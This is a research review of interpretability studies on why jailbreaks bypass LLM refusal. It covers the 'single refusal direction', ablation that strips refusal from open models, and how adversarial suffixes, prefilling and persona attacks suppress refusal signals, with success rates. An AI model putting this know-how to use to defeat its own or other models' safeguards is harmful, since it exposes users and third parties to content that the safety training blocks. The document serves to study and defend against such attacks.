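# Jailbreaks that a single refusal direction does not explain

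## What does it mean that a single direction controls refusal?

Refusal is when a chat model declines a request, such as when a user asks for help with a phishing scam and the model replies that it can't help. A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues. Given a harmful question, a base model tends to continue the text, perhaps with another question. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow ordinary instructions and decline harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks include role-play stories, long runs of examples, and text that looks like gibberish.

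Much of the research since 2024 on why jailbreaks work starts from a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they reported that each of 13 openly available chat models has a single direction in its internal activity that controls refusal. The models answered harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction and refused harmless ones when they added it.

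### From a request to the first word of the reply

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes up through a stack of layers: 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3 8B, 80 in the larger Llama-3 70B. No layer overwrites what it receives. Each one computes something and adds the result to the vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

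Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention heads produce the attention output by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information at each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, explains that this design is convenient to study because the residual stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so researchers can examine each contribution separately. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

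A chat template wraps each user message in fixed markers. The ones after the message, called the assistant-start tokens, mark the start of the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same in every conversation, but attention heads can carry information about the whole request into them, and the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last one. They are therefore a sensible place to look for anything inside the model that might make it more likely to refuse before it has written anything.

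A vector with thousands of entries marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. A vector's projection onto a direction is how far the vector extends along it. Before 2024, researchers had found directions that track whether a statement is true or what sentiment a text expresses.

### How Arditi and colleagues found the direction

They had started out looking for something else. As they recount in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post that preceded the paper, they first hunted for the particular heads and neurons behind refusal, found the rough outline of a circuit and learned little from it. So they tried a coarser hypothesis. Perhaps many different harmful requests all give rise to one intermediate feature, and once that feature is in the residual stream the model writes in a refusing mode. If so, erasing the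 feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal. (One of the project's supervisors later remarked that "most concepts are single directions" had seemed close to standard wisdom at the time, and that the attention the paper drew came as a surprise.)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" runs the model on 128 harmful requests from three existing collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. At each layer and each assistant-start token, it averages the residual stream over each group and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. Averaging reduces the effect of anything specific to one request, so the difference reflects whatever consistently separates the two groups. That may not be refusal, because the harmful requests were both harmful and likely to be refused, and subtracting the averages does not separate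 those two properties.

This gives one candidate vector for every pairing of layer and token, about 160 in Llama-3 8B. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, using a quick score, the log-odds that the reply opens with the model's usual refusal words. Among the candidates that met three conditions, they picked the one whose removal gave the lowest score on harmful requests. Adding the vector had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction in the last layers may represent only the word "I" at the start of "I cannot".

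For nine of the 13 models, the selected vector came from the last assistant-start token. The selected layers ranged from about a quarter to a little over three-quarters of the way through the model. The procedure selects a vector for the same effects that the paper later reports, so the main tests had to use fresh requests. In the earlier blog post, the team selected only for blocking refusal, and the vector also induced refusal, which is slightly stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

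### Ablation and addition, with numbers

Call the chosen vector r, and call the same arrow scaled to length one r̂. Ablation removes the part of an activation vector h that lies along r̂:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

The dot product in the brackets is the projection. Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and every token, after each attention and MLP output, so that no later layer could write the direction back in. Addition is gentler in one respect. It changes a single layer, the one r came from, though again at every token:

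h′ = h + r

Suppose a model's residual stream had only three numbers, which averaged (2, 4, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference r is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0, 0.6, 0.8).

Now a harmful request produces h = (1, 5, 5). Its projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 4.2, 5.6) and leaves (1, 0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. A harmless request produces (3, 2, 1), with a projection of 2. Adding r turns it into (3, 5, 5), with a projection of 7, the same as the harmful request's. Neither operation changes the first number, because the first component of r is zero.

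Ablation sets the projection onto the refusal direction to zero for every input, so the model can no longer use that direction. The average harmless request in this toy model has a projection of 1.4, so ablation doesn't make a harmful request look like a typical harmless one.

### What happened to refusal

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For the removal test, Arditi and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories from fraud to physical harm. They scored each answer twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

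Before the direction was ablated, the models refused nearly every request. Afterwards, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers across the set. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. Most of the answers still labelled safe were harmless replies rather than refusals. For example, a Llama-3 70B model without its refusal direction agreed to prove that the Earth is flat, then explained that it is round. The ablation doesn't simply block certain words, since a Llama-3 8B model without the direction could still recite a refusal sentence on request. It also lowered the models' scores on standard benchmarks only slightly.

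The opposite test added the direction while models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models began to refuse requests they normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. The strength of the effect varied a good deal between models, though. On the validation requests, the average log-odds of a refusal opening after addition was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, barely better than even odds.

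Later work has reproduced the basic effect in newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formulas to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but contrasts requests that the model refused with requests that it did not, instead of harmful requests with harmless ones. Refusal still fell when the direction was removed and rose when it was added. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests whether the effect is specific to the refusal direction, since any large enough change might disrupt a model. In eight models, adding the model's own direction to neutral text raised refusal by between 0.04 and 0.39, and adding half as much raised it less. Random directions of the same size raised it by at most 0.02. However, Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the amount of refusal left after removal in newer open models depends on the model family.

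### What "necessary and sufficient" covers

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. In their experiments, "necessary" means that a model's refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests falls sharply when the projection is held at zero everywhere, and "sufficient" means that a model refuses plainly worded harmless requests when r is added at one layer. Both claims are about refusal rates over about a hundred requests.

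"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports results that complicate its claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. It tested models with the direction removed on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark whose classifier judges whether an answer does what a harmful request asked. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests when it had no system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation), but with only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The 13B version fell from 61.0% to 6.9% and the 70B version from 62.9% to 4.4%. The same instructions barely affected Qwen models. Something other than the removed direction was evidently keeping Llama-2 from complying, though the attack success rate doesn't show whether the models refused outright or evaded the requests in a softer way. So the direction is necessary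 for refusal in these Llama-2 models when they have no system prompt, but that looks doubtful when they have the default one.

Even if a direction is sufficient to cause refusal, it may not be the only one that is. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate the limits of such evidence. An intervention that changes refusal shows that intervening there has this effect under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism, because other pathways may do the same job. Barez and colleagues make the same point about this direction, noting that a model may also represent refusal in structures that nobody has identified yet. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it does in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where they report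 several distinct refusal directions that act like one shared control when researchers intervene on them.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm" or "danger", and that they call it the refusal direction for convenience. They also extracted the direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, which had not been trained to refuse. The base models' activations along it were already high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal the model had already learned. Because that signal predates refusal training, it is more likely to have begun as a representation of content than as a decision to decline.

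### What probes, steering and patching can prove

Most of the evidence about jailbreaks comes from three techniques, and they do not support the same conclusions.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues list the ways a good score can mislead: the probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on the output. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by projecting the probe's direction out of the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. This is the same arithmetic as ablating the refusal direction. A change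 in behaviour is good evidence that the model uses the information, but no change proves little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction, such as r, to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Because steering is an intervention, it can show that a direction controls behaviour. But a large enough push can drive activations to values that no real input produces, and the model's response there may not reflect how it normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a feature that fires on names a model doesn't recognise. Strong steering with this feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer factual questions, but steering at values the feature takes on natural inputs did almost nothing. To check that their tests could detect a real effect, they ran them on a refusal direction too, and it did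 have an effect at natural values. This is about the best available evidence that refusal steering doesn't work only because the push is unnaturally large.

A separate worry is that many vectors may steer a model equally well, so a vector that works is not necessarily the one the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of vectors for traits such as formality and sentiment. In one case, the two vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, yet the outputs hardly differed. The result is more a caution than a refutation, because they did not test refusal and their comparison would also treat two vectors as equivalent if both had equally little effect.

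Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the model's internal states, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one state, such as a single layer's output, with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that state carries information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test isolates its effect. For refusal, the pair might be a harmful request and a harmless request of the same form.

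Copying a state from a run that refuses into a run that complies tests whether the state is enough to cause refusal, while copying the other way tests whether refusal depends on it. If either of two attention heads can trigger refusal by itself, disabling one changes nothing because the other still works, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither head matters. Real models do have such backups, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of the effect of a missing component. The method also rests on assumptions that papers often leave unstated. One of these, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), is that the patch has not activated a normally dormant pathway.

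Whichever intervention a researcher uses, showing that it changes refusal on the tested prompts does not show that it will do so on new jailbreaks, as Joshi and colleagues point out. Arditi and colleagues ran their main tests on requests with no jailbreak attached. They traced the effects of only one jailbreak inside a model, an adversarial suffix (a string added to the end of a request), and they did this in the smallest of their 13 models.

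## When does a jailbreak count as unexplained by the refusal direction?

The refusal direction explains adversarial suffixes better than it explains any other jailbreak. An automated search produces these strings, which usually look like gibberish.

### What a suffix does inside the model

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding text. At the last token before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction, which is the projection onto that direction divided by the length of the residual stream vector. The similarity was high for the requests alone and stayed high with random suffixes, but it fell to about the level of harmless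 requests with the adversarial suffix.

Because the residual stream is a sum, they could also work out which attention heads produced the projection. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. With the adversarial suffix added, these heads contributed much less, and their attention shifted from the request to the suffix. The suffix can't have changed the activations at the request's tokens, because it comes after them and a token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens. So the signal was still present on the request, but little of it reached the point where the model begins its reply.

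This was one suffix in one small model, and Arditi and colleagues observed the shift in attention without testing whether it caused the jailbreak. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested for causation on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They then sampled 1,000 successful attempts and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking attention to the assistant-start tokens almost always made the jailbreak fail, while blocking it to other parts did so only occasionally. To check whether the suffix mattered only because it made the model open with an agreeable phrase, they repeated the test with such a phrase already in place. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the assistant-start tokens still defeated more than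 60% of the attacks.

They ran the opposite test on 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attempt at the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the assistant-start tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most failed attempts succeed. The suffixes that worked on the most requests also tended to contribute more of what attention delivered to the last token (rank correlation 0.55 at layer 20). This trend held even among attempts that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

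This is good evidence about the route a suffix uses, but it doesn't establish that the suffix disrupts the refusal direction at the end of that route. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributed without determining which directions it strengthened or weakened.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. For every pairing of request and suffix, they measured the "push", meaning how far the suffix lowered the activations' projection onto the refusal direction, and how far it moved the activations at right angles to that direction. A larger push went with more success in every model. One standard deviation more push multiplied the odds of success by about three in Llama 3.2 1B and by over 20 in the other three models. Movement at right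 angles had a smaller effect, increasing success in two models and reducing it in the other two.

### Why the suffix result does not cover every jailbreak

When a reader asked about jailbreaks in 2024, the team that found the refusal direction replied that it had examined suffixes but not yet other methods in this way. Some later papers make stronger claims. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) says suffixes have the same effect as ablation, and infers that successful jailbreaks should show reduced alignment with the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ablating the direction simulates the core mechanism that jailbreaks exploit. We call this view, that jailbreaks work by lowering the same signal that ablation removes, the strong account.

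The ablation experiments show that a model stops refusing when its projection onto the refusal direction is removed. They don't show that the projection is gone whenever a model stops refusing, so a jailbreak could prevent refusal in some other way while the projection remains.

Xie and colleagues trained models to refuse even while the refusal direction was being ablated at random layers and tokens. In a version of Llama-3 8B with only this training, ablation had a 0% attack success rate. If jailbreaks do only what ablation does, this model should have resisted them too. It did resist handwritten jailbreaks (0%) and most requests recast as programming tasks (5.2%). But adversarial suffixes succeeded 50% of the time, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, succeeded 83.7% of the time.

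The full method also trains the model to recover from harmful openings, and it cut those two figures to 2.0% and 0.4%. But Mistral 7B still answered 73.5% of the requests recast as programming tasks. These results show that protecting a model against ablation is not enough to protect it against jailbreaks, including the kind that the strong account explains best. They don't refute that account, since retraining may have moved refusal onto a new signal that suffixes can suppress in the same way.

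### Four predictions

The strong account makes four predictions that researchers can test.

If the refusal direction explains a jailbreak, successful attempts should lower the projection onto it more than failed ones do. If failed attempts lower it just as much, the drop doesn't explain why the others succeeded. Suffixes meet this condition. Ball and colleagues found that, for each model, the three most successful suffixes reduced alignment with the refusal direction a lot, while the three least successful barely reduced it.

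Restoring the projection should also restore refusal. The size of the restoration is important here. Since adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, a researcher who adds enough of it may get a refusal from any prompt, however the jailbreak worked. A fair test puts back only what the jailbreak took away:

h′ = h + (p_plain − p_jailbreak) r̂

Here p_plain and p_jailbreak are the projections for the plain request and its jailbroken version. If a jailbreak lowers the projection from 7 to 2, the test adds exactly 5r̂. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a related design. At the assistant-start tokens, it adds back the part of the harmful–harmless difference that the role-play removed and checks whether refusal rises. It also removes the projection onto that difference from plain harmful requests and checks whether refusal falls.

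A third prediction is that different families of jailbreak should have the same effect inside the model. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) provides some support. It studied suffixes, automatically refined prompt templates and many-example prompts in four models, and found that attention to the harmful request fell as each attack became more effective. The comparison replaced parts of the jailbreak with a placeholder, so extra text competing for attention doesn't fully explain the fall. However, jailbreaks that all reduce attention to the request need not all reduce the projection onto the refusal direction.

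Finally, if a jailbreak does nothing more than ablating the refusal direction does, the jailbroken model's answers should be about as accurate and complete as the ablated model's. Ablation hardly affects scores on most standard benchmarks, so much worse answers would mean that the jailbreak also does something else, though it could still have changed the projection onto the refusal direction.

### Four ways the account can fall short

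A jailbreak can leave something unexplained in four ways, which differ in what happens to the refusal signal.

| Shortfall | What happens to the refusal signal | What remains to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained fall | It drops | How the prompt lowered it |
| Unregistered harm | It never forms, because the model does not register the request as harmful | Why the model missed the harm |
| Overridden signal | It is present, and the model complies anyway | What outweighs or bypasses it |
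| Lost signal | It forms and disappears later | What removes it, and when |

Only an overridden signal contradicts the strong account outright. When the signal falls for unexplained reasons, the account correctly describes the last step but doesn't explain the steps before it. Adversarial suffixes were partly such a case in 2024, but work on attention has since explained much of the fall they cause.

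The projection is also low when the model doesn't register harm, so the refusal direction alone can't distinguish unregistered harm from an unexplained fall. Telling them apart requires a separate measure of whether the model registers harm, such as the harmfulness direction. *HARC* (2026) measured both directions while models read three kinds of jailbreak. A persona jailbreak lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, which looks like an unexplained fall. Requests recast as programming tasks lowered both signals and ended up close to harmless prompts, which looks like unregistered harm. The third jailbreak, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, drove the harmfulness signal below zero but activated the refusal signal, and the model still complied, which shouldn't happen on the strong account.

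Prefilling shows why an overridden refusal signal is easy to confuse with a lost one. The model processes the request before it reaches the attacker's opening words, so its activations at the last token of the prompt are exactly the same with and without the attack. If the signal is present there but fades once the reply begins, a researcher who looks only at that token will wrongly conclude that something overrode it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that prefilling cut refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. Adding a harm-related direction back during the first half of the reply raised refusal to 42%, while adding it during the second half, at double strength, raised refusal to only 6%. The attack therefore seems to take effect early in the reply, though these results don't establish whether the refusal signal itself fades there.

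### How measurements can mislead

A projection is measured at a particular layer and token, and the choice can change the result. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) patched activations at the final token and at an earlier one where refusal begins to form. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching the earlier token produced refusal rates of just over 0.6, compared with about 0.3 for the final token. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching at the final token produced slightly higher refusal rates, but only once the patch covered six tokens and so overlapped with the earlier position. A jailbreak could therefore appear to leave refusal intact or to destroy it, depending on where the researcher measures it.

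The choice of measure matters too. Cosine similarity falls when the projection shrinks, but it also falls when the rest of the vector grows. Take the vector (1, 5, 5) and the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The projection is 7 and the cosine similarity is 0.98. If a prompt changes the first number to 10, the projection is still 7, but the cosine similarity drops to 0.57. This is a real concern for suffixes, since they also move activations at right angles to the refusal direction. (Cosine similarity isn't simply the wrong measure, because each layer rescales the vector before using it.)

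A projection of zero on the refusal direction is not necessarily neutral. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) found that ablation alone, which sets the projection to zero, makes some models incoherent. They got better control by combining ablation with a deliberate addition along the direction. It is therefore safer to compare a jailbreak's projection with the one that harmless requests produce in the same model.

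Averaging the projection onto the refusal direction over all attempts can make a large effect on the successful ones look small. Suppose a jailbreak works on 30% of requests, lowering the projection from 7 to 2 on those and leaving it at 7 on the rest. The average is 5.5, a drop of 1.5 rather than 5. Averaging over successes alone can also mislead, because it may combine jailbreaks that work for different reasons.

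*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) responds to that second problem by explaining one jailbreak at a time. Kumar and Ahuja start with a request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. They then copy individual features, at individual tokens, from the refused run into the answered one until the model's first word matches the original refusal. In Llama-3.1 8B this took about six changes on average. For one jailbreak, two changes in a middle layer were enough. One strengthened a feature that fires on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that fires on harmless requests for code. But when they analysed the same jailbreak at an earlier layer, the last change strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and they could not explain why that led to refusal.

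All these tests depend on how the researcher decides whether a model has refused. Many papers search the reply for stock phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 and acknowledges two kinds of error. A reply that contains one of the phrases but goes on to comply counts as a refusal, while a reply that declines in unusual words counts as a successful jailbreak, as does gibberish if it is long enough. Scoring only the first word takes less compute but can miss refusals, because some suffixes get a model to agree in its first sentence and refuse in its second. A second judge that reads the content of the answer is useful for catching these errors.

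The push away from the refusal direction predicts suffix success very well, but that alone doesn't show that the push causes the success. Ball and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.2 by changing the search for suffixes so that it also favoured a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at two of the others. The rise is some evidence of a causal role, though the altered search may have changed the suffixes in other ways too.

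They also tested whether a request's own alignment with the refusal direction affects how easily suffixes jailbreak it. When they rephrased requests to change their alignment, jailbreak success fell as alignment rose, but the correlation was only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. Rephrasing changes many other things about a request too, so these weak correlations don't show that its alignment is unimportant.

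Interventions also need controls. When Kwon replaced the model's state at the start of a prefilled reply with the average state from harmful requests, refusal returned in 100% of cases. The average state from harmless requests also restored refusal in 100% of cases, so this result does not show that the missing harm signal was responsible. Either replacement disrupted the reply that the attacker had started. Adding only the harm-related direction was a better test. It restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size, although some random directions reached 60%.

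*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports a clearer difference for the refusal direction itself, in prompts where questioning a proposition had weakened refusal. Shifting activations along the direction restored refusal in 11 of 13 cases, while a random shift of equal size restored it in 1. The gap is large, but the 13 cases were selected.

A failure to restore refusal can also mislead, because turning refusal back on may be harder than turning it off. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B two-option questions and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer. Copying a single token's state from the answering run into the refusing run made the model answer every time, but the reverse copy never produced a refusal. Copying three tokens' states instead of one raised the refusal rate to 84%.

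They also calculated the average difference between the answering and refusing states. The pairs differed in much the same way, with at least 84% of the difference, by the paper's measure, lying along this average direction at the layers they examined. But adding or subtracting this direction did not reliably switch the model between answering and refusing. The model in this experiment refused because the prompt told it to, not because the request was harmful, but Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with harmful requests. So a jailbreak may have worked by lowering the projection even if the model still complies after a researcher restores the projection at one token.

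## Do different jailbreaks leave the same trace inside a model?

If every jailbreak works by lowering the same signal, a role-play story and a string of gibberish should change a model's activations in similar ways. Two groups looked for a common trace and reached opposite conclusions. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that a vector taken from one kind of jailbreak also works against other kinds, and suggest a common mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found that what predicts success for some attack methods often fails to predict it for others, and conclude that different methods exploit different features.

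### Vectors that defeat other jailbreaks

Ball and colleagues (Ball also led the suffix study described earlier, with a different team) collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak. These included personas, strict rules about style, requests buried among unrelated tasks, and adversarial suffixes. For each type, they ran 282 requests with and without the jailbreak and compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. The average difference is the jailbreak vector:

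v = average of (h with the jailbreak − h without it)

Both versions of a pair contain the same request, so its topic largely cancels out and the vector captures what the jailbreak adds.

Ball and colleagues ran their main tests on four models on which many jailbreaks work: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each model, they built vectors for the 12 to 14 jailbreak types that worked well on it. These vectors were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. As a check, they built a vector for translating the request into Italian, which seldom works as a jailbreak, and another for the contrast between happy and sad statements. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

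They then took 20 successful attempts of each type, none of them used to build the vectors, and subtracted one vector at a time from every token while the model answered. They scaled the vectors to the same length and included a random one as a control. The table shows how many attempts still succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard and by hand.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without their harmfulness component |
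|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |

The averages include each vector's effect on its own type of jailbreak, but that is only one of about a dozen types. Even vectors built from gibberish suffixes worked. Those built from suffixes tailored to each request stopped every attempt in three models, and one built from a single fixed suffix let through only 2% in MPT 7B. The weakest vector in the four main models let through only 14% of attempts. The evidence from Llama models is more limited because few jailbreaks worked on them. The Llama 2 figures come from 37 attempts and two types of jailbreak.

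This is strong evidence that the vectors have something in common, but not that the jailbreaks work in the same way. If a vector contains some of the refusal direction in reverse, subtracting it could defeat a jailbreak however the jailbreak works. Subtraction also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 percentage points. Among the four main models, Qwen was the one where the vectors worked best. The Vicuna and MPT models lost at most 2.8 points and the Llama models at most 5.

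Ball and colleagues looked for what the vectors share by building a harmfulness vector, which contrasts harmful requests with harmless rewrites of them. In most models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to this vector. But the size of the drop did not correspond to the success rate. Jailbreaks that buried the request among unrelated tasks caused some of the largest drops without having the highest success rates, while one persona jailbreak succeeded on about 96% of requests in Qwen with a fairly small drop. Adding the harmfulness vector also makes models refuse harmless requests, and it is built in nearly the same way as the refusal direction. The vector therefore can't show whether a jailbreak hides the harm or only weakens the refusal.

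Removing the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector before subtracting it reduced the vectors' advantage over a random vector by about half or more in every model but MPT (last column of the table). The vectors also became less effective in the two other Llama models, but the paper prints an identical figure for both, so one may be a copying error. In MPT the removal made almost no difference, so the vectors there must share something else that affects refusal.

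Removing the component hardly changed how similar the vectors were. Much of what they share therefore has little to do with harmfulness, and some of it may have little to do with jailbreaking. A jailbroken prompt is usually longer than the plain request and contains more instructions, and these differences alone could push activations in a common direction. The Italian control doesn't rule this out, because translating a request adds no instructions.

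### Probes that fail on new methods

Kirch and colleagues studied what separates successful jailbreak attempts from failed ones. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests in five models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. (They report 10,800 attempts, though 35 × 300 is 10,500.) They used the HarmBench classifier to judge each answer, and trained probes to predict success from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers.

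A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, so it can only detect a property that lies along one direction. Kirch and colleagues compared it with two nonlinear probes, a small MLP and a small transformer, which can also respond to combinations of numbers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the training and test sets contained the same jailbreak methods, the probes were over 80% accurate in the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% in Gemma and Qwen.

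In the harder test, probes trained on nine of the ten most successful methods were tested on the tenth. Average accuracy mostly fell below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only a few exceeded 80%. This was true of both linear and nonlinear probes. Every type of probe transferred consistently better in Ministral than in the other models.

A less interesting explanation for this failure is that the probes may have learned to recognise the methods rather than what makes them work. If a persona works on 90% of requests and a spelling trick on 5%, a probe could predict success quite well just by detecting the persona, but that wouldn't help it with a new method. Success rates did vary this much. In Ministral, the median method worked on 26% of requests and the best on over 90%. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures across the whole data set, but that doesn't balance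 them within each method. Some of the tests must also have been noisy, since the best method in Llama 3.2 3B worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of the 300.

Accuracy also depends on the score a probe uses as its cutoff between success and failure. If a new method raises all of a probe's scores, the probe may label nearly everything a success while still ranking real successes above failures. *BASIS* (2026) shows how much this distinction can matter when detecting prompt injection, a related task in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on one of six injection types ranked examples of the other types perfectly, but a probe trained on all six had better-calibrated confidence. Detecting an attack is probably easier than predicting whether it will work.

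Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change the models' behaviour. They added or subtracted a fixed multiple of the linear probe's weights at every token in a middle layer. For the nonlinear probes, they adjusted activations in small steps until the probe's output approached a chosen target. They tested both methods on 100 plain harmful requests and kept only settings that hardly affected MMLU scores. The MLP probe gave the best results in both directions. Pushing towards compliance nearly doubled the attack success rate, and pushing towards refusal worked better than a simple round of safety fine-tuning.

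They take this as evidence that models encode the causes of jailbreak success nonlinearly. But the two interventions also differ in that the linear one applies the same push to every input, while the nonlinear one adapts to each. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose had already shown that carefully choosing how far to push along a single direction improves control. A fairer comparison would use a linear probe that also adjusts the push for each input to reach a target.

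The intervention results also cast some doubt on the claim that each method has its own features. A probe trained on a mixture of methods could steer models on requests with no jailbreak, so it had captured something that affects compliance in general. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist which their probes can't capture.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies compare different things. A jailbreak vector is the difference between a request with a jailbreak and the same request without one. The probes are meant to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. A toy model shows how both results could hold at once.

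In a toy example, a residual stream has three numbers, and the first is the projection onto the refusal direction. Attacks A and B both lower the first number by 5 on every request. Attack A succeeds only when it also raises the second number, and attack B only when it also raises the third. A vector built from attack A contains the drop of 5, so subtracting it restores the refusal signal under attack B. But the first number is equally low in successes and failures, so a probe trained to predict when attack A succeeds relies on the second number and does no better than chance on attack B.

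In this model, both attacks need the shared drop, but the drop doesn't explain why some attempts succeed and others fail. The refusal direction would be part of the mechanism, but testing whether successful attempts lower the projection more than failed ones would not show this.

Nobody has shown that real models behave like this. The two studies have only one model in common, Llama 3.2 3B, and the jailbreak vectors were least effective there. On average, 14% of attempts still succeeded against them, compared with 57% against a random vector. The studies also used different attacks. Ball and colleagues left out requests written in two standard encodings, and they note that prompts with many examples may work quite differently. Kirch and colleagues included prompts with many examples and prompts with altered spelling.

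A better test would build a success-minus-failure vector for each method in one model and subtract it during attacks that use the other methods. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) comes close to this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. It built directions from 50 jailbroken and 50 refused examples in one category of harm, such as violence or financial harm, and each direction greatly reduced attack success in four other categories. Directions built from different data sets also transferred. This suggests that a contrast between success and refusal can generalise across topics and data sets, but not that it does so across deliberately different methods.

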